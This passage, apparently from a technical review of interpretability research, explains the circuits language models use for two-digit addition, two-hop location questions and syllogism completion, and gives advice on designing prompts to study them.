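The last row seems to make the others unnecessary. But on the period-100 circle, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would change the answer. The short periods separate neighbours well. A simple way to see this is to score each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the right answer on each circle, and add the scores with equal weights (which a real model need not use):

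| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The strongest competing answers differ from the correct sum by 10, and GPT-J does make such errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If GPT-J were failing to carry, the answers that are 10 too low should come mostly from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind, and suspect that the errors arise when the model converts the helix for the sum into logits.

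They also traced how GPT-J does the addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the two operands' helices to the last token. MLP blocks in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and MLP blocks in layers 19–27 convert it into an answer. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly when all but about 1% of the neurons were fixed at their averages.

It is still unclear what happens in layers 14–18. Finding the coordinates of the sum of two angles takes products, as in cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where GPT-J computes them. They therefore have good evidence about how the model represents the numbers before and after adding them, but not about how it adds them. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use other methods as well.

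### Two paths through 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues started from features rather than a geometric model. They drew the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then plotted which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activate each feature at "=".

One path through the graph handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup-table feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths, of varying precision, estimate the size of the sum. Features for "about 30" and "about 59", among others, lead to a feature for sums near 92. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is most likely 95, and features for that answer appear only near the end of the model.

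Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the size estimate has to be within 5 of the correct sum. If the sum is 95, an estimate of 92 is good enough, but 89 would favour 85. The size paths can't work from the tens digits alone, because a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. To choose between them, the model also needs the rough size of the units digits, which is an approximate form of the carry.

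Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers. Reversing the rough-size features of the operands suppressed the size paths without affecting the last digit. Together, these results show a double dissociation between the last-digit and size paths, though on only one prompt.

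They also explain why the model would need lookup-table features. A simple unit adds up its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one such unit, fed directly by the operands, activated for every sum equal to 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. The unit's totals for 1+3 and 2+4 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1+4 and 2+3, so at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must also activate it, even though neither equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the operands and representing their sum.

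### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B were enough for most of the circuit's performance. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and found many simple patterns. One neuron activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was in a certain range or left a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic and the model's whole method a "bag of heuristics".

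An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the heuristic predicted. Nikankin and colleagues then set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. On prompts to which that heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts. They say accuracy didn't fall further because some of the neurons don't activate on every prompt their heuristic covers, and because several heuristics support each answer.

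The sums that the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics than the sums it got right, so a shortage of heuristics didn't cause the mistakes. But those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of mechanism already explained most of the accuracy at the earliest training checkpoint with good arithmetic, so it doesn't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

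Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories by eye, which they list as a limitation. A neuron that activates for every sum ending in 5 fits both "remainder heuristic" and "wave with period 10".

### One mechanism or several

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the neurons with the waves. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP block, whose outputs feed the model's representation of the sum. Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24% when they set these neurons to zero, but only to 86% when they set all the other neurons in the block to zero.

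The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron activates periodically as the sum increases, and its output points along the Fourier features with the same period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as the cosine table suggests.

So a group of neurons can jointly write a Fourier feature while one neuron in the group carries out a heuristic. Ameisen and colleagues also regard the heuristics, the helix and their own features as largely compatible. Their last-digit path corresponds to the period-10 circle, and their size paths correspond to the long periods and the straight line.

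Feucht and colleagues may also have found part of the missing multiplication. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLP blocks multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. On questions about months and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading for each number. On plain addition, all 28 mixed the two numbers in both readings, so the role of the multiplication is less clear there.

Zhou and colleagues attribute remainders mainly to attention, while the studies of GPT-J and Llama find that attention heads mostly move the operands and MLP blocks do the arithmetic. Fine-tuning or the wording of the prompts could explain this difference, or GPT-2-XL may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues also found important features for numbers that start with particular digits, which don't fit any of the helix's periods. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama by changing its Fourier features,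 they had to make the new values ten times their normal size, so the model probably doesn't rely on those features alone.

The same 28 neurons also help answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts this to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "6+8=" into a different question about months, the model usually answered "February". Patching in the other direction produced 14, and sometimes 114, which has the same position as 14 on all six circles. A question about dates would therefore be a poor non-arithmetic control.

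### Calculation or lookup

The lookup-table features make it hard to say that addition uses computation and recall uses memory. But a table of digit pairs needs only 100 entries, and the entry for 6 and 9 applies to 36+59, 26+39 and every other sum with those last digits. A child who adds in columns has memorised the same table but, unlike a child who recites answers, combines its entries by a rule that works for new numbers.

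By that standard, large models are somewhere in between. They combine partial results, so they can handle far more sums than they have stored parts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine many memorised rules, which is neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, call the Clock method an algorithm. Some of this disagreement is over the word "algorithm", since a fixed set of circles also stops working when numbers exceed its longest period.

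Longer numbers are a better test than the choice of word. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) reports that training can give a model periodic number representations while its accuracy still collapses on sums with more digits than it trained on. This failure isn't conclusive, because the model may be failing to represent the longer numerals rather than failing to add them. But it does mean that finding periodic representations in a model doesn't prove it has learned a general procedure.

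Small models can learn to carry systematically. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found carry values arranged around part of a ring in a transformer trained on multiplication, and cites earlier work that found carry circuits in small addition models. It argues that this is consistent with the heuristics in large models, because ordinary training text never required those models to learn a systematic carry. If so, large models lack a carry circuit more because of their training data than because they are transformers.

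The useful difference between "The capital of Texas is" and 36+59 is that the model very likely stores the complete answer to the first but not to the second. Both prompts still draw on memory in the MLP blocks, so a circuit made of whole blocks may look similar for the two even if the neurons inside are quite different.

### Choosing addition prompts

Operands from 10 to 99 with a sum below 100 are a sensible default. A model is most likely to have memorised single-digit sums, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. The range contains 3,240 ordered pairs, 1,260 of which require a carry. All three models Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on large operands, so the sets with and without a carry should have operands of similar size.

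Some models need extra words in the prompt to answer at all. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much better results from GPT-J and Pythia after adding "Output ONLY a number." Ameisen and colleagues needed "calc:" for a smaller model and kept it for Claude. These words may bring extra components into the circuit, so every addition prompt in a set should use the same wording.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares sums with no carry, sums with one carry, sums with a carry through every column, sums whose digits misleadingly suggest a long chain of carries, and a random mix. With two-digit operands and sums below 100, only the no-carry and one-carry types are practical. 36+59 and 41+54 make a good pair because both equal 95 but only the first needs a carry, so any difference between their circuits can't come from a difference in the answer.

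The choice of wrong answer in the logit difference matters as much for addition as for recall. If the wrong answer is 85, from the corrupted prompt 36+49, the experiment detects only the size paths. The short periods contribute nothing because 85 has the same remainders as the correct answer, 95. If the wrong answer is 94, from the corrupted prompt 36+58, or 96, the experiment detects mostly the last-digit path. To find the whole circuit, a researcher needs both kinds of corrupted prompt, or one such as 21+47 (68) that changes both the size and the last digit.

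Changing the operator instead, from "59+36=" to "59-36=", keeps the operands the same and tests what is specific to addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it. The representation of numbers is more widely shared, since the helix did nearly as well as the full vector when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number. Changing the operator will therefore tend to miss the parts of the circuit that represent and move the operands, which changing the operands would pick up.

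What the first answer token tests depends on how the model tokenises numbers. Llama3.1-8B has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, Pythia-6.9B for 0 to 557, and GPT-J for 0 to 361 after a space. Published accounts disagree about GPT-2. Zhou and colleagues put the limit at 520, while *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* reported that GPT-2's tokeniser splits most two- and three-digit numbers. It is safest to run the tokeniser on the exact prompt and answer, including spaces.

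Gemma-2-9B gives each digit its own token, so its first answer token for 36+59 is "9". To produce it, the model must first account for the carry from the units, since 3 + 5 is only 8. For 41+54 the first token is also "9", but the model can get it from 4 + 5 alone. If the corrupted prompt for 36+59 is 36+58, both answers start with "9", so the logit difference between their first tokens is always zero.

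A researcher can test the last digit in a model that tokenizes each digit separately by using the prompt "36+59=9" and scoring "5" as the next token, but the prompt then supplies the tens digit, so the size paths contribute much less. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for these models, because column addition needs separate digits. The same text may therefore be a different task for Gemma than for Llama.

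## Two-hop location prompts

A two-hop location prompt names a place and asks for a fact about the larger place that contains it. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to find the state (Texas) and then that state's capital (Austin). The prompt never mentions Texas, which researchers call the bridge entity because it connects the two facts. They call each fact a hop, so Dallas to Texas is the first hop and Texas to Austin is the second.

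Models often know both facts needed for a two-hop question but fail to combine them. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions such as "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" The models knew 86–91% of the second hops but answered only about half of the full questions correctly. A two-hop prompt therefore requires something that two separate recall prompts don't, and the main candidate is the right timing of the two recall steps.

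### The depth argument

"The capital of Texas is" contains the word "Texas", so every layer of the model can use it. With the Dallas prompt, the model has to work out "Texas" first, and only later layers can use the result. Each layer has its own weights and runs once per prediction, in a fixed order. The second hop can therefore fail even if the model knows the fact:

1. Early MLP blocks add "Texas" to the residual stream at the position of "Dallas".
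2. An attention head in a later layer copies "Texas" to the final position, "is".
3. A layer after that has to supply the capital of Texas.
4. If only earlier layers hold that fact, the model can't retrieve it, because those layers have already run.

The model can answer by this route only if "Texas" reaches the position where the model looks up the capital before the last layer that can turn "Texas" into "Austin". Suppose layers 5–15 can do this lookup. If "Texas" arrives at layer 9, six later layers can still do it. If "Texas" arrives at layer 17, none can, though the model would still complete "The capital of Texas is" correctly.

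As with "The capital of Texas is", the lookup could happen at the place name rather than at "is", but the model would still have to find the state in an earlier layer than the capital.

The limit might not apply if a model stores the capital of Texas in both early and late layers. Damage to the early copy might then reduce accuracy on the Texas prompt more than on the Dallas prompt, although both have the same answer. The two prompts could therefore dissociate in both directions.

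### Evidence that the steps happen in order

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this order in six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

They used a method called Patchscopes to find out when each name appears inside the model. They copied the vector for one token at one layer into a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the text. If the model then named John Lennon, they took the vector to represent him.

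On questions the models answered correctly, this recovered the bridge entity from the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") in 46–75% of cases, and the answer from the final position in 71–86%. On average, the bridge appeared in an earlier layer than the answer:

| Model | Number of layers | Layer where the bridge first appears | Layer where the answer first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
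| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

These averages fit the depth argument, but they don't establish the order on any single question, because the method sometimes recovered only one of the two names. The gap in LLaMA 3 70B is also small, at less than four of 80 layers.

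Biran and colleagues then blocked attention from the final position to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two methods to look for the bridge entity at the final position. At least one of these three tests detected information moving to the final position in 78–97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers.

In all six models, MLP blocks produced the final answer as their top token more often than attention did. Geva and colleagues found the opposite for single-hop prompts in GPT-2. The discrepancy could come from the difference between single-hop and two-hop prompts or from differences between the models. To tell which, a researcher would have to run both kinds of prompt on the same model.

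If the depth argument is right, the bridge should appear later when the model fails. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on average, three layers later than on correct answers. It also appeared later in three of the other models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Late resolution can therefore explain only some of the failures.

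### Back-patching

If the second hop fails because the bridge arrives too late, supplying the bridge to earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran a question the model had got wrong and saved the vector at one position in a later layer. They then reran the question, inserted the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the layers after it run as usual. In the invented example above, where "Texas" arrives at layer 17, layers 5–15 could look up the capital if "Texas" were inserted at layer 5.

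Back-patching at the end of the first hop corrected from 32% (LLaMA 2 13B) to 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the failures. At the final position, it corrected from 36% (LLaMA 2 13B) to 62% (Pythia 12B). Patching at the final position worked better in all four LLaMA models, which suggests that their failures more often occur in later stages of the process.

These rates are generous because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any combination of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some successes may be luck. The researchers say the method isn't a practical way to improve answers, since only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

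The pattern of layers that worked is hard to explain by luck, however. At the final position in LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching succeeded most often when it moved a vector from an upper layer to a lower one. At the end of the first hop, inserting the vector into the upper layers didn't work. This is what the depth argument predicts, but back-patching also gives the model more processing, so its success doesn't show whether the later layers lack the fact or the model needs more layers to finish.

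Shi controlled the timing more directly. In questions that described the bridge, for example as "the country of citizenship of" a person, Shi replaced the vector at the end of the description with the model's vector for the correct country, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". Inserting it in layers 2–10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or 6–12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the insertion achieved most of the gain from naming the country. Inserting the same vector in late layers didn't help.

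Finding the bridge entity "Texas" inside a model is weak evidence that the model uses it. Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge in 41–78% of the questions that the models got wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies, in which models often retrieved the bridge correctly but their higher layers did not use it. To test whether a model uses the bridge, researchers have to change its representation and see whether the answer changes to match.

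### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

If the model had simply associated Dallas with Austin, it would still have answered "Austin" after the change to the state features. The swap also suggests that the second hop works for more than one state, since the later layers produced the capital of California in a prompt about Dallas.

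The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Both paths can raise the logit of "Austin", much as several components add to the right answer in additive recall. The swap shows that the Texas path is strong enough to decide the answer, but not that the model relies on it alone.

### Replications in open models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using individual MLP neurons instead of learned features. They found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

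The positions of the neurons roughly follow the order of the two steps. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the "Texas" neurons in layers 6 and 21, the "say a capital" neurons in layers 17–23, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31, the last two of the model's 32 layers.

Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, so the suppression removed information about which state was meant but not that the question was about a capital. They picked the multiplier separately for each group, which makes the results look somewhat cleaner than they would with a single fixed multiplier.

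Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 state-capital questions. In those cases, the model completed the first hop and gave the bridge entity as its answer.

*ADAG* found similar groups in the same model without human help. It groups neurons by the prompt words that activate them and the answers they promote, then has a language model describe each group. Before ablation, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, probably as the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state.

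"Austin" was still the most likely answer after that ablation. This is consistent with a direct path from Dallas to Austin, but the "Dallas Texas" group may have missed some of the neurons that represent Texas.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* tested whether the bridge appears across many prompts, using Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions. The bridge was a US state in 50 questions and a country in the other 50. GPT-5 mini described the features in each graph and sorted them into groups, producing a group for the bridge on 97 prompts. Human reviewers found bridge features that GPT-5 mini had missed in two of the other three graphs, and no bridge features in the third.

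GPT-5 mini was given the original prompt and Gemma's likely answers when it sorted the features, which may have biased it toward finding the missing state. The steering tests are better evidence. Suppressing the bridge group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Both effects occurred whether or not Gemma had originally answered the prompt correctly, so its wrong answers may come partly from a bridge representation that is present but too weak.

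In Gemma, the same procedure put 60% of the transcoder features into groups, but only 22% of the neurons. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is" (Montpelier), it found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons. A missing bridge in one graph could therefore mean that the method failed to find it.

### Shortcuts

Dallas and Austin often appear in the same text, such as a list of cities in Texas. A model could learn to output "Austin" whenever a prompt contains "Dallas" and "capital", without using Texas. The Dallas prompt would then be a single-hop prompt with an unusual relation, and comparing it with "The capital of Texas is" would reveal little about how models combine facts.

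Biran and colleagues filtered out questions that the model could answer with part of the prompt missing. For the Dallas prompt, this means testing "The capital of the state is" and "The capital of Dallas is". A model that answers "Austin" to the first is probably guessing a popular capital, and one that answers "Austin" to the second may have linked the two cities directly. The two tests removed 10–14% of the questions, depending on the model.

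The filter can wrongly reject some prompts and wrongly keep others. A model may treat "The capital of Dallas is" as a careless question about Texas and go through Texas to answer it, in which case the filter rejects a genuine two-hop prompt. The filter also wrongly keeps any prompt whose shortcut works only with the full wording.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used a stricter rule, excluding questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the model's training text. In their example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could guess "United States" because that name often appears near hers, or because it is a common answer.

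Few location prompts would pass this rule, because almost any sizeable city appears in some text with its state's capital, as Dallas certainly does with Austin. This makes a shortcut possible but doesn't show that the model used one. The swap to California is direct evidence that the model used its representation of the state, whatever was in the training text.

### New facts

Researchers can also rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts that form two-hop chains. For some chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, to encourage a general circuit for combining facts. They then tested the models on other chains, for which they had taught only the separate facts. The models could recall these facts, and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning,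 but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Balesni and colleagues called this failure the "two-hop curse". Models did better when only one of the two facts was invented, and could sometimes combine it with a fact they had learned in pre-training. The depth argument may explain this. Pre-training repeats real facts in many contexts, so a model may store some of them in layers late enough for the second hop. But fine-tuning on a new fact may not store it in those layers.

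Shi found evidence that fine-tuning causes part of the problem. After teaching models new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, Shi asked them for the head of state of that person's country. The models could repeat 97–100% of the new facts but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. In 25–56% of their errors, they answered with the bridge, such as "Japan".

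CaKE, a knowledge-editing method from 2025, is meant to fix this by adding practice questions that use each new fact in reasoning. Shi found that it did no better on these questions, answering 27–34% correctly. It did better on a standard two-hop test, but only on questions whose answers had appeared in its training text.

The Dallas prompt shows why such tests can mislead. Suppose researchers teach a model that the capital of Texas is Houston. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model can simply repeat "Houston". If they instead teach it that Dallas is in California, it has to combine the new fact with one it already knew to answer "Sacramento". In the standard test for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 questions were like the Houston example.

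Shi then replaced the fine-tuned models' vector for the bridge with the vector the original model produces when given the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this alone raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. The models could still do the second hop, but fine-tuning had trained them to output "Japan" without making them represent the person's country as Japan.

Shi's own editing method, LEGIBLE, therefore trains the model to represent the new bridge correctly as well as to state the new fact. If h is the model's vector for "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e is the original model's vector for "Japan", the method adds this term to the training loss:

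‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The term is zero when the two vectors match. With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 54% for the unedited model on the original facts. The other two models also did better with edited facts than with the original ones. These results come from the method's inventor and need independent replication, but they are a reason not to treat the failures on invented facts as typical. A model may combine facts from pre-training better than facts it learned in fine-tuning.

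### Answers without written reasoning

Larger models can combine some facts without writing out any steps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts mention both Tesla's death and radon, so a model is unlikely to answer by recalling a direct link between them.

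Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. All three models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The large models in *ImplicitHop* scored similarly on chains of two recalled facts.

Large models can answer two-hop questions, but unreliably, and their accuracy depends heavily on the question. Greenblatt's scores don't measure how the models reach their answers. The circuit evidence comes mostly from smaller models and questions about capitals, which are probably among the easiest two-hop questions because both facts are common in training text.

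### Choosing location prompts

Before using a two-hop prompt, a researcher should test each hop separately, in this case with "Dallas is in the state of" and "The capital of Texas is". If the model fails either one, a wrong answer to the full question isn't evidence that it can't combine facts. Prompts where the model knows both facts but still answers wrongly are worth keeping as a separate set, because comparing them with the successes can reveal which step fails.

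The city's name should identify only one state. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* includes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", with Dover, the capital of Delaware, as the expected answer. But North Carolina has a larger Wilmington, so "Raleigh" would also be correct.

The bridge and the answer should not begin with the same token. The same set includes a prompt for the capital of the country containing Cancun. The bridge is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, so a model that stops after the first hop still gets the first token right. Oklahoma and Oklahoma City cause the same problem in prompts about US states.

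Using several cities from the same state in the prompt set makes it easier to find the component that represents the bridge entity, the state. A component that represents Texas should respond similarly to Dallas, Houston and Laredo, and differently to Oakland. A component that responds only to Dallas more likely represents the city. The set should also cover many states, since a circuit found only on Texas prompts may be specific to Texas.

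A city with only a weak link to the capital makes shortcuts less likely. Fort Smith, Arkansas, probably appears near "Little Rock" less often than Dallas appears near "Austin". But the model may also be less sure which state a small city is in. Biran and colleagues' test of leaving out "the state containing" is a quick check for shortcuts, though a model may still go through the state to answer the shortened prompt.

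The wrong answer in the logit difference determines which hop the experiment measures. With "Sacramento" as the wrong answer, the experiment mostly reveals the components that identify the state, as in single-hop recall. Using "Texas" instead also reveals components that promote capitals in general, because they help the model get from the state to its capital. To measure both hops, a researcher can run the experiment with each wrong answer.

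## Syllogism completion prompts

A syllogism completion prompt requires a model to join two links, as the Dallas prompt does, but it states both links. In "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the first premise links A to B, the second links B to C, and the model must supply C. B is the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. It has the same role as Texas, which the Dallas prompt leaves unstated.

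When the terms of a syllogism are letters, no stored fact gives the answer, so the model has to find it in the prompt and move it to the final position. Researchers therefore expect the model to rely mainly on attention heads.

Kim and colleagues chose this form, which logicians call Barbara, because it is common in everyday language and valid whatever its terms mean. They scored each prompt by

logit difference = logit of the right term (C) − logit of the middle term (B)

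and counted a positive difference as a success. Guessing between the two terms would therefore give an accuracy of 50%.

The middle term is an unusual wrong answer because it gives "all A are B", which follows from the premises but only repeats the first one. The score therefore measures whether the model draws the new conclusion rather than whether it avoids an invalid one.

### Induction heads

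An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. If the prompt contains "K R" and later "K" again, the head promotes "R". *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, credits Olsson and colleagues with the discovery and describes a mechanism made of two heads:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "R" now records that "K" came before it.
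2. At the second "K", the induction head searches for a position with that record, finds "R" and copies it.

This works for sequences that never occurred in training, because the heads match tokens instead of recalling them. But on a syllogism it gives the wrong answer, B, because the prompt ends in "A are" and the only earlier "A are" was followed by B.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Kim and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, because performance on the task rises sharply between the small and medium versions of GPT-2. They used 90 prompts with letters as terms and found a circuit with four stages. In the table, 11.10 means head 10 in layer 11.

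| Stage | Position | Main heads | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long induction | The last "are" | 9.9, 12.1 | Copy B from the first premise |
| Duplication | The second B | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Detect that B has occurred before |
| Suppression | C | 11.10 | Lower the logit of B |
| Moving | The last "are" | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Carry information from C's position to the end |

The long induction heads match the pair "A are" rather than a single token. They push the model toward repeating the first premise.

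The correction begins at the second B, where four induction heads attend to the full stop after the first B. The full stop's position contains the information that B came before it, and the heads copy this to the second B's position, which marks that B as a repeat. From the position of C, head 11.10 attends to the second B and writes a signal against B. To check the signal's direction, Kim and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate how attending to each of the 26 letters affects the logits of all 26. They found that attending to a letter strongly lowered that letter's logit.

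C's position now holds both C and a signal against B. The three mover heads attend to this position and bring its contents to the last "are". There, information favouring B arrives from about layer 10 and information favouring C from about layer 14. Kim and colleagues call this internal error correction and note that it differs from how a human expert would apply a rule of inference.

An attribution graph would miss much of this because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Head-level methods, such as the one in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, are better suited to syllogism prompts.

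### What the two corruptions isolate

Kim and colleagues located these heads by activation patching with two kinds of corrupted prompt. Middle-term corruption changes only the second B, which gives "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". The premises no longer connect, so B becomes the right answer. The letters A, B and C remain in the prompt, so patching in an activation from the original prompt can raise the score for C only if that activation carries information about the link between the premises. This test identified head 11.10 and the path from the second B to C.

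All-term corruption changes every letter, giving "All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all D are", but the score still compares the logits of C and B. The clean and corrupted prompts have the same structure, so their activations differ mainly in which letters they carry. A clean activation raises the score if it brings C to the end of the prompt or suppresses B, and lowers it if it brings B. Of the nine heads with unusually large effects, four favoured C and five favoured B.

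Neither corruption distinguishes joining two premises from detecting a repeated letter. Changing the second B to D breaks the chain, but it also removes the repetition. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, but an invalid one could separate the two explanations. For example, "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" repeats B but has no valid conclusion linking A to C. If head 11.10 suppressed B as strongly on this prompt as on the valid ones, it would be responding to the repetition.

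### Ablation and other valid forms

When Kim and colleagues replaced the circuit's heads with their average outputs, a few at a time, the logit difference fell. When they kept those heads and ablated all the others, the model recovered its full performance. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers or "All ... are" with "Each ... is".

The ablations covered only attention heads, so every MLP block was still working in both tests. The tests therefore show that the circuit's heads are sufficient without the other heads, but the MLP blocks may do essential work too. No test measured whether ablating the circuit harms unrelated tasks, so it's unknown whether the circuit is specific to syllogisms.

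Next, they tested the circuit on all 15 syllogism forms that are valid whether or not their terms refer to anything. It was both necessary and sufficient for the four on which the model was at least 60% accurate. One of these is Barbara itself. The table shows these four and three of the others:

| Form | Prompt (the right answer is C) | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. Therefore, some A are | 84% | Yes | Yes |
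| Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. Therefore, some A are | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. Therefore, no A are | 59% | Yes | No |
| Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no A are | 8% | No | No |
| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are | 4% | No | No |

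An accuracy of 4% is far below chance. On Camestres, the model nearly always ranked B above the correct answer, as it would if it were repeating "No A are B". Datisi, Disamis and Dimaris don't have this problem, because "A are" never occurs in their premises. Across all 15 forms, accuracy averages 29% when the subject of the first premise is A and 53% when it is B. The position of the letters seems to matter a good deal, although the forms also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain a negative.

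### Pythia, Llama and Qwen

Kim and colleagues repeated the patching in three other model families. The two smallest Pythia models, 70M and 160M, failed the task and showed no stable pattern. Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B were 99% and 100% accurate on letters, and information moved through them much as it does in GPT-2 Medium. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B were also 100% accurate, but they suppressed the middle term at the last position instead of at C.

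Pythia-1B had a suppression pattern similar to Pythia-410M's but was only 30% accurate. A model can therefore have the mechanism without reliably getting the answer right. The evidence for these models is weaker than for GPT-2 Medium, because it comes from patching and suppression heads that the researchers selected by hand.

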